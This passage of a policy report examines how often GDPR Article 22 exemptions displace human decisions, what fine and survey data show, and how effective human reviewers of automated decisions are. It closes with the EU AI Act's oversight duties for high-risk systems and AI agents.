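The missed deadline also allows a useful comparison. If a platform uses the same fraud software in Italy and in a country without the new rules, an authority could compare how many flagged drivers the platform suspends in each country and how many it later reinstates. If both figures were the same in the two countries, the Italian employees who sign off on suspensions would probably be adding little. The comparison would fail if the platform introduced human sign-off everywhere at once, so researchers would also need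 figures from before the change.

Platforms do not have to publish any of this. Every two years they must evaluate the effects of individual decisions, and workers and authorities can ask to see the evaluations, but the directive does not require them to include the time spent on each case or the number of alerts that staff rejected. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, with particular attention to subcontracting and the presumption of employment, but the review clause does not mention human decisions.

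## How often exemptions displace human review

Nobody appears to have published how often companies rely on the exemptions in Article 22, or how often authorities accept or refuse them. The available figures cover fines, complaints and public awareness. A small number of decided cases show how the exemptions fared in disputes that reached an authority or a court. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the earlier rule, in the 1995 directive, was little used in practice. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), Article 22 first came before the EU's Court of Justice in 2023. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes a growing number of national rulings.

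### Sixteen outcomes

The Future of Privacy Forum collected early rulings on automated decisions in a 2022 review. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, discusses later rulings as well. The partial count below covers the driver, courier and credit cases already described, plus the Swedish authority's March 2022 fine against Klarna Bank, taken from Mike. It omits the other rulings in the 2022 review and the Buona Scuola, AMAS, Caixabank and Grindr cases that Mike also names.

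The bank Klarna used software to make credit decisions and detect fraud. In its privacy notice, it listed the types of data involved, such as contact and financial details, but did not say which circumstances would always lead to a refusal. The authority fined Klarna for this lack of transparency. Mike's account of the fine mentions no exemption.

Each outcome in this count is one ruling's decision about one company. The Uber appeal over closed accounts counts twice, because the court treated three drivers differently from the fourth. Where a higher court replaced a judgment, only the later ruling counts. The count excludes cases under other rules, such as Mevaluate and the Berlin solar company. It also excludes the Austrian scoring case that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof left unresolved, the labour court judgments on Foodinho, and German civil suits over credit scores. Including the German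 suits would probably add some refusals, since credit agencies rarely have an exemption to rely on.

| Outcome | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 held not to apply | 1 | Uber, the driver it had interviewed (2023) |
| No exemption claimed, as far as is public | 9 | Uber, default judgment (2021), three closed accounts (2023), pricing and ride allocation (2023) and fine (2026); Ola (2023); Klarna (2022); Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025); SCHUFA (2025); Hamburg credit cards (2025) |
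| Exemption refused | 1 | KSV1870 (2025) |
| Exemption accepted, with safeguards | 1 | Unsere Wasserkraft (2025) |
| Exemption accepted, without safeguards | 4 | Foodinho (2021 and 2024); Deliveroo (2021); Berlin bank (2023) |
| Total | 16 | |

Authorities accepted an exemption in five of the sixteen outcomes. It was probably the contract exemption each time, although the Berlin bank might have relied on consent. The exemption let software make the first decision but never removed the right to human review afterwards. In four of the five cases, people had no effective way to use that right because the company had broken Article 22(3).

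The exemptions therefore displaced a prior human decision in at most five outcomes and did not displace all meaningful review in any. The true number may be lower than five, because a company that loses an exemption may drop the software instead of hiring someone to decide. Foodinho, for example, might have dropped its score.

In the largest group of cases, the company apparently claimed no exemption. Uber mostly insisted that humans had made the decisions, and the credit cases were mainly about explanations. Mike considers Article 22's combination of a prohibition, exemptions and safeguards a strength because it lets companies use algorithms lawfully while people keep some protection. On these figures, the safeguards are the weak part, since they were missing in four of the five cases where the company needed only to provide them to comply.

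Only one outcome depended on scope, meaning whether Article 22 applied at all. But in March 2021 the Amsterdam district court had placed all the disputed Uber account closures and Uber's ride-matching system outside Article 22, so the same count two years earlier would have made scope look much more important. For future cases, Mike proposes treating an effect as significant if software flags, downranks or penalises someone in a way that changes their later opportunities, but not if it merely fails to select them for one transaction. A courier would then have a claim over a lowered score but not over a single missed order. People whose cases fail this test have little reason to sue, so few of them will appear in a count like this one.

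### Which classifications could change

Several of the sixteen outcomes are uncertain, and with so few cases each one matters.

The Italian decision on Deliveroo and the Berlin decision on the bank count as accepted exemptions only because the authorities found breaches of Article 22(3), which implies that they accepted an exemption. The Hamburg fine might also count. The European Data Protection Board lists the case in its annual report (EDPB (2026)) as a breach of Article 22 and of customers' rights in individual automated decisions, but does not say which paragraph the company breached.

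Uber's 2026 fine would count as a refusal if the Dutch authority turns out to have considered and rejected the contract exemption. SCHUFA could count as one too, because the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorised its scoring. The one refusal in the table is also open to question. The Austrian authority checked all three exemptions and found that none covered KSV1870, but the company had mainly argued that it made no decision. If the table counted only exemptions that a company expressly claimed, it might have no refusals.

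Unsere Wasserkraft is the only company in the table with adequate safeguards, though a stricter reader would call those inadequate too, because the company had explained almost nothing about the customer's score.

Excluding the two inferred acceptances lowers the number of accepted exemptions from five to three of sixteen (19%), while adding Hamburg to the original five raises it to six (38%). Neither change produces a case in which an exemption lawfully removed human review altogether. Foodinho accounts for two of the cases.

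### Why five in sixteen is not a rate

Exemptions displace a prior human decision in about 31% of the sixteen outcomes, but this share can't be generalized to automated decisions across Europe because the outcomes are not a random sample. They were included partly because the exemptions, or their absence, made them interesting, which alone probably raises the share.

Most of the cases also began with a complaint or a lawsuit, often with help from a union or a campaign group. The case law therefore doesn't include people who received a refusal by email and tried another company instead of complaining.

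Authorities do not publish many of their decisions either. The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines but says in its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025* (2025) that, judging by random samples, the real number is significantly higher. One reason is that some countries treat publication as a separate penalty. CMS added 440 fines to its main count in the year to 1 March 2026. European authorities reported 2,161 fines for 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. The database apparently captures only about a fifth of the total, though the two periods differ by two months and CMS may have added some older fines.

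The gap is especially large in Germany. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) describes a data set, drawn mainly from the CMS database, that contains 218 German enforcement actions since 2018. German authorities issued 499 fines in 2025 alone. Some of those fines could easily concern automated refusals that only the authority and the company know about.

Since 1 September 2026, the Dutch authority has had to publish decisions that impose an administrative sanction, unless the law on open government prevents it, according to the Dutch official gazette (Staatscourant, 2026). This should make breaches easier to count, but it won't reveal many accepted exemptions, because the authority has no sanction to impose when it finds an exemption valid and the safeguards adequate.

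Lawful use of an exemption is the hardest to count. A bank could refuse 50,000 loan applications a year under the contract exemption and never appear in the table, provided it explained each refusal and corrected its mistakes when customers complained. A bank whose 50,000 rejected applicants all gave up without asking for human review would not appear either. The Austrian energy supplier appears only because one customer complained to the authority about being refused.

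Government decisions are also nearly absent, although public bodies may well be among the heaviest users of automation. A document published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) calls automated decision-making indispensable for public bodies in practice. Such decisions normally rest on the legal exemption. The table mentions that exemption only because KSV1870, and perhaps SCHUFA, lacked it.

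Calculating a real rate would require company records of how many solely automated refusals they issue, which exemption they rely on, how many people ask for review and how many refusals staff overturn. Authorities could collect this information with the method they used in 2025, when, according to the EDPB, 32 of them jointly examined how organisations handle requests to erase data and 764 organisations responded. The 2026 joint action on transparency would be a good opportunity to ask about exemptions, because companies must already tell people when they make solely automated decisions. Organisations that answer such surveys may be more careful than those that don't, but their answers would still include lawful decisions that never lead to a case.

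### How many fines concern automated decisions?

CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) reports that by 1 March 2026 the CMS database contained 2,685 fines with a known amount and date, worth about €6.11 billion in total. CMS sorts them into nine types of violation, such as a missing legal basis, poor security or failure to respect people's rights. None of the nine is specific to automated decisions, so a fine for unlawfully letting software refuse customers could fall under any of several types. Individual entries may name the articles that a company breached, as Deliveroo's does, but an article number does not show whether anyone claimed an exemption.

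Seven of the sixteen outcomes above were fines. Six of those predate the CMS cut-off, equal to about 0.2% of the database's total. The true figure is probably higher because the count is partial, but even ten times as many fines would be only about 2%.

The fines other than Klarna's total about €836 million, and Uber's makes up 99% of that. The total is a poor measure of the cost of denying people human review, because several of the fines were also for other breaches.

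A single large fine can also distort totals for all GDPR fines, making it look as though authorities have suddenly become much stricter about Article 22. The EDPB reports the 2025 total as €1.15 billion in its text and €1.16 billion in its table. Ireland and France issued only 88 fines between them, but these account for 88% of the larger figure. Slovakia issued the most fines, 542, but they averaged less than €900. PPC Land calculates that Uber's 2026 fine alone equals roughly 72% of the €1.15 billion total.

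The Dutch authority, which imposed that fine, issued four fines in 2025, totalling €1.2 million. *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Monterie, 2026) reports that it received more than 13,500 complaints and tips that year, 75% more than in 2024. That is about one fine for every 3,400 complaints and tips, but the ratio is only a rough guide, since an authority can settle a complaint without a fine, and a fine often follows a complaint from years earlier. The main problem areas were access to data, cameras at work, and cookies and tracking software, but not automated decisions, according to Linklaters' *Dutch Data Protection Authority complaints report 2025* (2026). In Portugal, the authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines.

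Courts may also cancel a fine. PPC Land reports that the cyber risk firm Alliance Risk found that about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines announced by May 2026, or nearly 40%, had been annulled or was under challenge. Courts had annulled €761 million, about 11% of the total, and the rest of the €2.8 billion was still pending. The €2.8 billion comes from six very large fines out of 2,879 enforcement actions, and none of the six is in the table above.

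Courts cancelled the fines against Amazon and OpenAI for reasons that had little to do with whether the companies had followed the law. A Luxembourg court cancelled Amazon's €746 million fine because the authority had not assessed whether the company was at fault. A court in Rome cancelled OpenAI's €15 million fine because jurisdiction had passed to the Irish authority.

Alliance Risk finished its analysis before the Dutch authority fined Uber for automated suspensions, and its list of challenged fines omits two earlier ones that Uber is also contesting. If all three fines are included, about half of the total amount fined has been annulled or is in dispute. Uber's appeal matters more for Article 22 than that percentage does, because if Uber wins, the total for the fines in the table falls from €836 million to about €11 million.

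### What people in the Netherlands know about the right

Review on request depends on people knowing they can ask for it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a survey for the Dutch authority in which 37% of respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention. The authority published the results in April 2026, a year after the research firm Invior carried out the survey.

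The right to human review is less familiar than other GDPR rights. Of the respondents, 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, and 81% knew they could have data corrected or deleted. Focus group participants considered human control of important decisions essential but had not realised they could demand it.

Invior invited 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. It weighted the results by age and gender and gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That margin does not account for self-selection. People who join a panel and answer questions about algorithms may know more about the subject than the general population, so actual awareness could well be lower than the survey found.

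The survey also listed an invented right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed that they had it. Some of the people who recognised the real right may therefore have been guessing. If 37% of those who don't know a right claim to know it anyway, then about 41% of respondents really knew about the right to human intervention, rather than the 63% who appeared to. This correction may be too large, because the invented right resembles Article 22, and someone who half remembered the real one could easily have chosen both.

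According to PPC Land, people with weaker digital skills were more often wrong about their rights. But it also reports that 40% of the most skilled group believed they had no right to human oversight, slightly more than the overall figure. Digital skill seems to help little with this right.

People who know about the right still can't use it if they don't realise that software made the decision. The survey described a job applicant whom several large companies had rejected, and only 39% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably involved. The figure was 36% for a person whom a housing provider never invited to a viewing. The housing example came from a real case in which software miscalculated a man's income and excluded him. He found out only by requesting his data.

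Nineteen percent of respondents said that an organisation had made a decision against them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the data protection authority, and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could and 27% did not know where or how. Another 20% did not think the matter serious enough, and 18% saw no point.

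Only about 280 people gave these answers, so the 5% who went to the authority number around fourteen. The question also covered any unexplained decision, whether or not software made it. Respondents probably remembered serious decisions better than minor ones, which would make complaining look more common than it is. Still, the answers suggest that authorities hear about a small fraction of the decisions people object to, and that not knowing the procedure is only part of the reason.

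### From 100,000 refusals to changed outcomes

A simple calculation shows how review on request can lose most of the people it is meant to help. Suppose that lenders use software to refuse 100,000 applications under the contract exemption. The number of refusals that a human reverses is then:

changed outcomes = refusals × awareness × request rate × reversal rate

Awareness is the share of rejected applicants who know they can ask for human review. The request rate is the share of those aware applicants who ask, and the reversal rate is the share of reviews that end in the applicant's favour. The scenarios in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

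| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 40% | 63% | 90% |
| Request rate | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| Reversal rate | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Applicants who know of the right | 40,000 | 63,000 | 90,000 |
| Reviews | 800 | 6,300 | 39,600 |
| Refusals reversed | 40 | 1,260 | 15,840 |

Some of the inputs come from the Dutch survey. Awareness is 63% if everyone who claimed to know the right did know it, and about 40% after the correction for guessing. In the high scenario, people know this right as well as they know their right to ask about their data, and they request reviews as often as respondents complained about unexplained decisions. The other request rates and all the reversal rates are invented.

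The same legal right could therefore change 40 outcomes or nearly 16,000, depending on the scenario. All three scenarios assume that every applicant who asks for a review gets one, so the differences don't come from whether the lender obeys the law.

In the middle scenario, the low request rate limits reversals more than low awareness does. If every rejected applicant knew of the right and nothing else changed, reversals would rise from 1,260 to 2,000. If awareness stayed at 63% but one in five applicants who knew of the right asked for a review, instead of one in ten, reversals would rise to 2,520. Making the request easy would therefore help more than an information campaign. For example, the refusal email could include a button that lets the applicant attach a payslip. The button would also tell applicants about the right when they need it.

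The reversal rate depends partly on how many people request review. The first to ask are probably those who are sure the lender made a mistake and can prove it. As more people ask, reviewers will see weaker cases and the reversal rate is likely to fall, so doubling the number of requests would produce fewer than twice as many reversals.

Replacing a prior human decision with review on request can leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 refusals are mistakes that a careful reviewer would reverse. In the middle scenario, review on request corrects 1,260 of them, about a quarter, and leaves 3,740 applicants wrongly refused. If an employee had carefully read all 100,000 files before the lenders refused anyone, all 5,000 applicants would have got their loans.

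At 30 minutes a file, the Austrian authority's figure for a credit check, employees would need 50,000 hours to read every file, compared with 3,150 hours for the reviews that people request. Each corrected mistake takes 10 hours of work in the first case and two and a half in the second, because applicants who ask are more likely to have been wrongly refused. The time saved is a real argument for the contract exemption, but the 3,740 people whom only a full review would help remain wrongly refused.

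The comparison also assumes that employees who read every file do it well. If they mostly approved what the software proposed and caught only a quarter of the mistakes, they would correct 1,250. Applicants as a group would be no better off than with review on request, and the lenders would spend sixteen times as many hours on review.

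## What human reviewers change

When software decides first, the harm to people depends on how many of its mistakes a human would have caught. In most experiments, reviewers catch few of them or add mistakes of their own. Yet companies often reverse decisions on appeal, probably in part because the person appealing can tell the reviewer what the software missed.

### Professionals who could overrule an AI

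In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. The bankers had to lend 100 points to whoever would repay more, and the recruiters had to hire whoever would solve more sums. About 500 people had already done the repayment and arithmetic tasks in a laboratory, so the researchers could check each choice against real results.

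Of the professionals, 460 chose without help and 951 saw recommendations from one of two AI systems. The researchers had built one system purely for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. The other, the "fair" system, ignored gender and nationality.

Professionals without AI did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and those who received AI recommendations did no better. Bankers with the accuracy-only system got back 110 points on average, against 109 for those without AI. Accepting every recommendation would have got them 120. Across the experiment, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

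The participants did not correct the system's bias either. They followed the biased system as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. They chose Italians less often when using the biased system, so their review let some of the software's discrimination through. German participants also discriminated on their own, preferring Germans even when the system was fair.

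The experiment was a hard test for the reviewers because few recruiters have practice predicting how many sums a stranger will solve, and the participants saw much the same characteristics that the AI had graded. By contrast, a loan officer who can read an applicant's tax return can add information. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes in a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

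But more information does not always protect reviewers from bad advice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience, even though they had the image in front of them.

Psychologists call the radiologists' mistake automation bias, which means trusting software too much. The bankers showed something closer to algorithm aversion, which means ignoring software that would have done better. The same reviewer can make both mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

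### Judges and child protection workers

Officials who make real decisions do overrule software, with mixed results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one experiment followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also covers a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a model more information, it became better at predicting these judges' decisions and worse at predicting the other judges' decisions, so the better judges may have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

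Other judges seem to have used their discretion less well. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), cited in the same review, found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from a tool's sentencing advice. A judge may have good reason to be lenient with a very young defendant, but the longer sentences for Black defendants suggest racial bias.

In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, participants judged defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score, and the score affected their judgements unequally by race. Later accounts disagree about whether the score made the judgements more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it did not, while *Man and machine* reports that it did, but that participants still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

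Reviewers' habits can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An agency that measured its reviewers only in a tool's first few months could misjudge how they behave later.

The most encouraging field evidence comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports about children to investigate. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment in which staff who had an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than staff who did not. The researchers estimated that these disparities were also smaller than the algorithm would have produced alone. For disparities in health, the advantage over the algorithm alone was not statistically significant.

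In nearly all these studies, a person used software to help make the decision before it took effect. The contract exemption removes the need for that human decision but keeps the right to human review on request. The studies are therefore better evidence about human decisions made with software than about reviews requested afterwards.

### How often appeals succeed

The largest records of review on request come from social media and online shops. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform that removes their content or restricts their account, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. In two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That total does not separate decisions made by software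 from those made by moderators.

The reversal rate varies widely between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, fully or partly, in 39% of them. The rate was under 10% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. SHEIN's software may be much worse than YouTube's, but the two companies also handle very different disputes. A seller who supplies a missing document, for example, may get a listing back even if removing it was reasonable at the time.

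Companies can also discourage complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered "manifestly unfounded". Some of these users were no doubt abusing the system, but the risk of suspension could deter people with a good case.

Users who lose in a platform's own review can go to an independent dispute body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, and platforms lost 85.5% of those that reached a decision. Many of the users probably won by default, so this rate does not prove that the platforms' own reviews are poor.

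Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions made by the centre, one of the dispute bodies, in the year to March 2026. The centre ruled against the platform in 88% of them, but in 72% of all its decisions it ruled for the user without seeing the content because the platform had not sent it. Where its staff could review the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. That figure includes complaints about harmful posts that a platform had left up. The rate was 52% for removed content and 35% for suspended accounts.

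The figure for suspensions covers fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases, because platforms rarely supplied the post behind the suspension. In the other cases it decided, the centre ruled for the user, but its decisions are not binding, and it does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry them out.

American health insurers also reverse many of the refusals that are appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. These insurers often require approval before a treatment. In 2024, 11.5% of their refusals led to an appeal, and 81% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals changed about 9% of all refusals.

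For 2025, MedCity News (2026) reports appeal success rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace. The figures do not show how many of the original refusals software alone made, so they are only a rough guide to automated decisions.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok reversed its original decision in 46% of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025. People choose whether to complain, so the share of all its decisions that were wrong may differ from 46%.

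In the same six months, TikTok removed 112 million pieces of content in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints. If all of them concerned those removals, users challenged about 14% of removals, and TikTok reversed about 6%. These percentages are rough because users can also complain about other decisions, such as account suspensions.

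The error rate for all removals would then be:

error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Here *a* is the share of removals that users challenge, *r* is the share of challenged removals that were wrong, and *u* is the share of unchallenged removals that were wrong. The complaint figures suggest that *a* is about 14% and *r* about 46%, but they don't include *u*. The overall error rate is 6% if every unchallenged removal was correct, 15% if one in ten was wrong, and 46% if unchallenged removals were wrong as often as challenged ones.

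The true value of *u* is probably below 46%, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to complain. It is unlikely to be zero, because some people with a good case do not know they can complain or do not think it is worth the effort.

The value of *r* is also uncertain because it rests on the assumptions that the reviewer was always right and that every reversal corrected a mistake. An insurer may refuse a treatment because a doctor left out a test result, then approve it when the result arrives. The refusal was wrong for the patient, but a careful employee with the same incomplete file might have refused it too.

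A company could estimate *u* by asking experienced staff to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Platforms' DSA reports include separate accuracy figures for automated moderation, as Maynard explains, but these can differ from reversal rates because they measure something else.

If a refused applicant's file lacked a test result, a person reading the same file before the refusal may well have reached the same outcome. A review afterwards can do better because the applicant knows what went wrong and can send the missing result. The contract exemption may therefore prevent fewer correct outcomes than one would expect from the loss of a prior human decision, at least among applicants who ask for a review.

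### The Dutch authority's conditions

The AP, the Dutch authority that later fined Uber, published draft guidance on human review in March 2025 and a final version in July. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), mainly concerns people who decide before an outcome takes effect, but the authority considers its points relevant to review on request too. The authority warns against using the document as a checklist because not every question suits every process, but five of its conditions are still useful as one.

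| Condition | What to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer overrule the software without fear of punishment? | Staff at Polish job centres rarely corrected the software because they feared the consequences |
| Competence | Does the reviewer understand both the decision and, broadly, how the software works? | An interviewer doubts her own judgement because software gave the candidate a 9 for leadership |
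| Information | Can the reviewer see and add facts that the software lacks? | Software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer cannot see his dentist appointment |
| Time | Does the workload leave enough time for each case? | Moderators at a large social network get a few seconds for each post |
| Records | Can the organisation show what reviewers did and how often they disagreed with the software? | The Dutch tax administration could not always show that human review was meaningful |

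Reviewers may be discouraged from changing a decision even when the rules allow it. The Polish staff were allowed to correct the software's profiles of jobseekers. But their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves, so it was safer for them to leave a wrong profile alone.

In Britain's 2020 exam controversy, as the EDPS recounts, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm.

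The order in which reviewers see information can also affect their decisions. A reviewer who first sees a red "high risk" label may read the rest of the file as confirmation of it. The AP suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the software's answer, then comparing the two. This takes longer, so a company with strict daily targets will probably be reluctant to do it.

Keeping good records can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software. A court needs to know who reviewed a case and why they upheld a refusal, but the Polish staff stopped making corrections partly because the system logged them. The AP acknowledges that monitoring can have this effect. An organisation could reduce it by requiring a short explanation whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the software, so that agreeing is no longer easier.

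The AP also recommends "mystery shopping", in which an organisation plants false results and checks whether its reviewers notice.

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, used software to select people as possible risks. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was concerned that meaningful human review did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet prove that it did, according to the Belastingdienst's published response. The AP's letter on such selections (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) requires meaningful human intervention before a person suffers any significant consequences.

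According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance requires manageable workloads, real authority to overrule the software, and monitoring of how often reviewers do so. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presents the document as practical help in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). A company that ignores it does not automatically break the law, but may find it harder to persuade the authority that its reviewers do more than approve the software's decisions.

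### Does human review make bad software acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment on risk scores with Chen, thinks lawmakers rely far too much on human review. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

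Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud, and has caseworkers approve each flag. The office can defend the purchase by pointing to the caseworkers. If the software harms someone, both the office and the seller can blame the caseworker who approved the flag. In an opinion article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green objects to presenting even "meaningful" human involvement "as an antidote to algorithmic harms".

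Green proposes that a public agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopts the algorithm.

The experiment with bankers and recruiters supports his doubts about reviewers. The GDPR also creates the kind of incentive he describes. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so a company can gain a legal advantage by adding a reviewer who corrects very little.

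A common reply is that people need human review for more than accuracy. They may want someone to listen to them and give reasons, even if the answer remains no. The AP links human judgement to dignity, because a person can respond to circumstances that a form doesn't cover. According to Hogan Lovells, explanations under the AP's draft guidance should let people check whether their data was used lawfully and accurately, ask for a human and challenge the decision. An applicant can also show a reviewer's written answer to a court.

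This reply is convincing only if the review is genuine. Software can list the reasons for a refusal without human help, and people can take a GDPR complaint to court without first asking the company for a review. Explaining a divorce or an illness to someone who has no power to change the result is not obviously more dignified, and a refusal that is openly automated might be kinder.

Genuine review is still valuable because it can correct mistakes in individual cases, which are outside the scope of Green's public approval process. An agency could win approval for its software by showing that it is right 98% of the time, but a claimant among the other 2% would still need someone to look at her file. Green's proposal also concerns government, and voters are unlikely to get a say over every bank's credit model, so a refused borrower has fewer alternatives to asking for human review.

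Reviewing individual decisions cannot repair a bad rule, such as Foodinho's formula for scoring couriers. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring final decisions after people have followed or overruled the AI, rather than testing only the software. A bank, for example, would check whether men and women with similar finances get loans equally often after loan officers make the final decisions.

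## What the record predicts for oversight of AI agents

The software in these cases mostly did one job, such as scoring borrowers or blocking drivers. An AI agent uses tools or accounts to carry out multi-step tasks without a human directing each step. A landlord could ask one to rent out an apartment, and it might answer enquiries, check applicants' credit, reject some applicants and send a lease to the one it chose.

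Article 22 of the GDPR covers an AI agent's decisions about people just as it covers any other software's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a legal duty to have humans supervise an AI system, whether or not an affected person asks. This duty has no exemption for contracts or consent. But it applies to most systems that decide about people only from December 2027, and it rarely requires a human to approve a decision before the decision takes effect.

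### Who has to oversee what

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. The listed uses include choosing job applicants and assessing people's credit.

The "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the rule as amended in July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

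Article 26 requires the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

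Neither article generally requires a person to decide before the system acts. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An authority could conclude that a very autonomous agent needs a person's approval before it rejects anyone, but the company could argue that it is enough for a person to watch a dashboard and be able to press stop.

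The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the affected person a right to an explanation. She can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, which Article 22 generally does not. But it gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

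The right in Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent, according to an opinion article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Privacy Laws & Business reports that a Bulgarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 86 entitles mobile phone customers to an explanation of the algorithm behind their bills, and whether courts can demand the source code.

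An applicant cannot waive these protections by ticking a box. Articles 14 and 26 bind the companies regardless of what she has agreed to, and only EU or national law can create exceptions to Article 86. The AI Act therefore protects against waiver much more strongly than Article 22 of the GDPR does.

### Avoiding the high-risk category

A company that cannot use consent to escape the oversight mandate can still try to show that its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if it does one of four things:

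- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of something a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the case;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that scores or ranks the applicants does more than a procedural task. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or finances, can never use the exemption, so most of the scoring in the cases above would not qualify. The guidelines are not binding. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported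 that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The provider makes the assessment itself. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced what it has to enter there. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot split an agent into one module that collects documents, one that ranks people and one that sends emails, then claim the exemption for the harmless modules. The Commission treats the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. Adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category either, although real human involvement does take a decision outside Article 22.

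Terms of service are a weak defence too. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Terms that forbid tenant screening would not exclude it from that purpose if the provider's examples or sales material promoted it.

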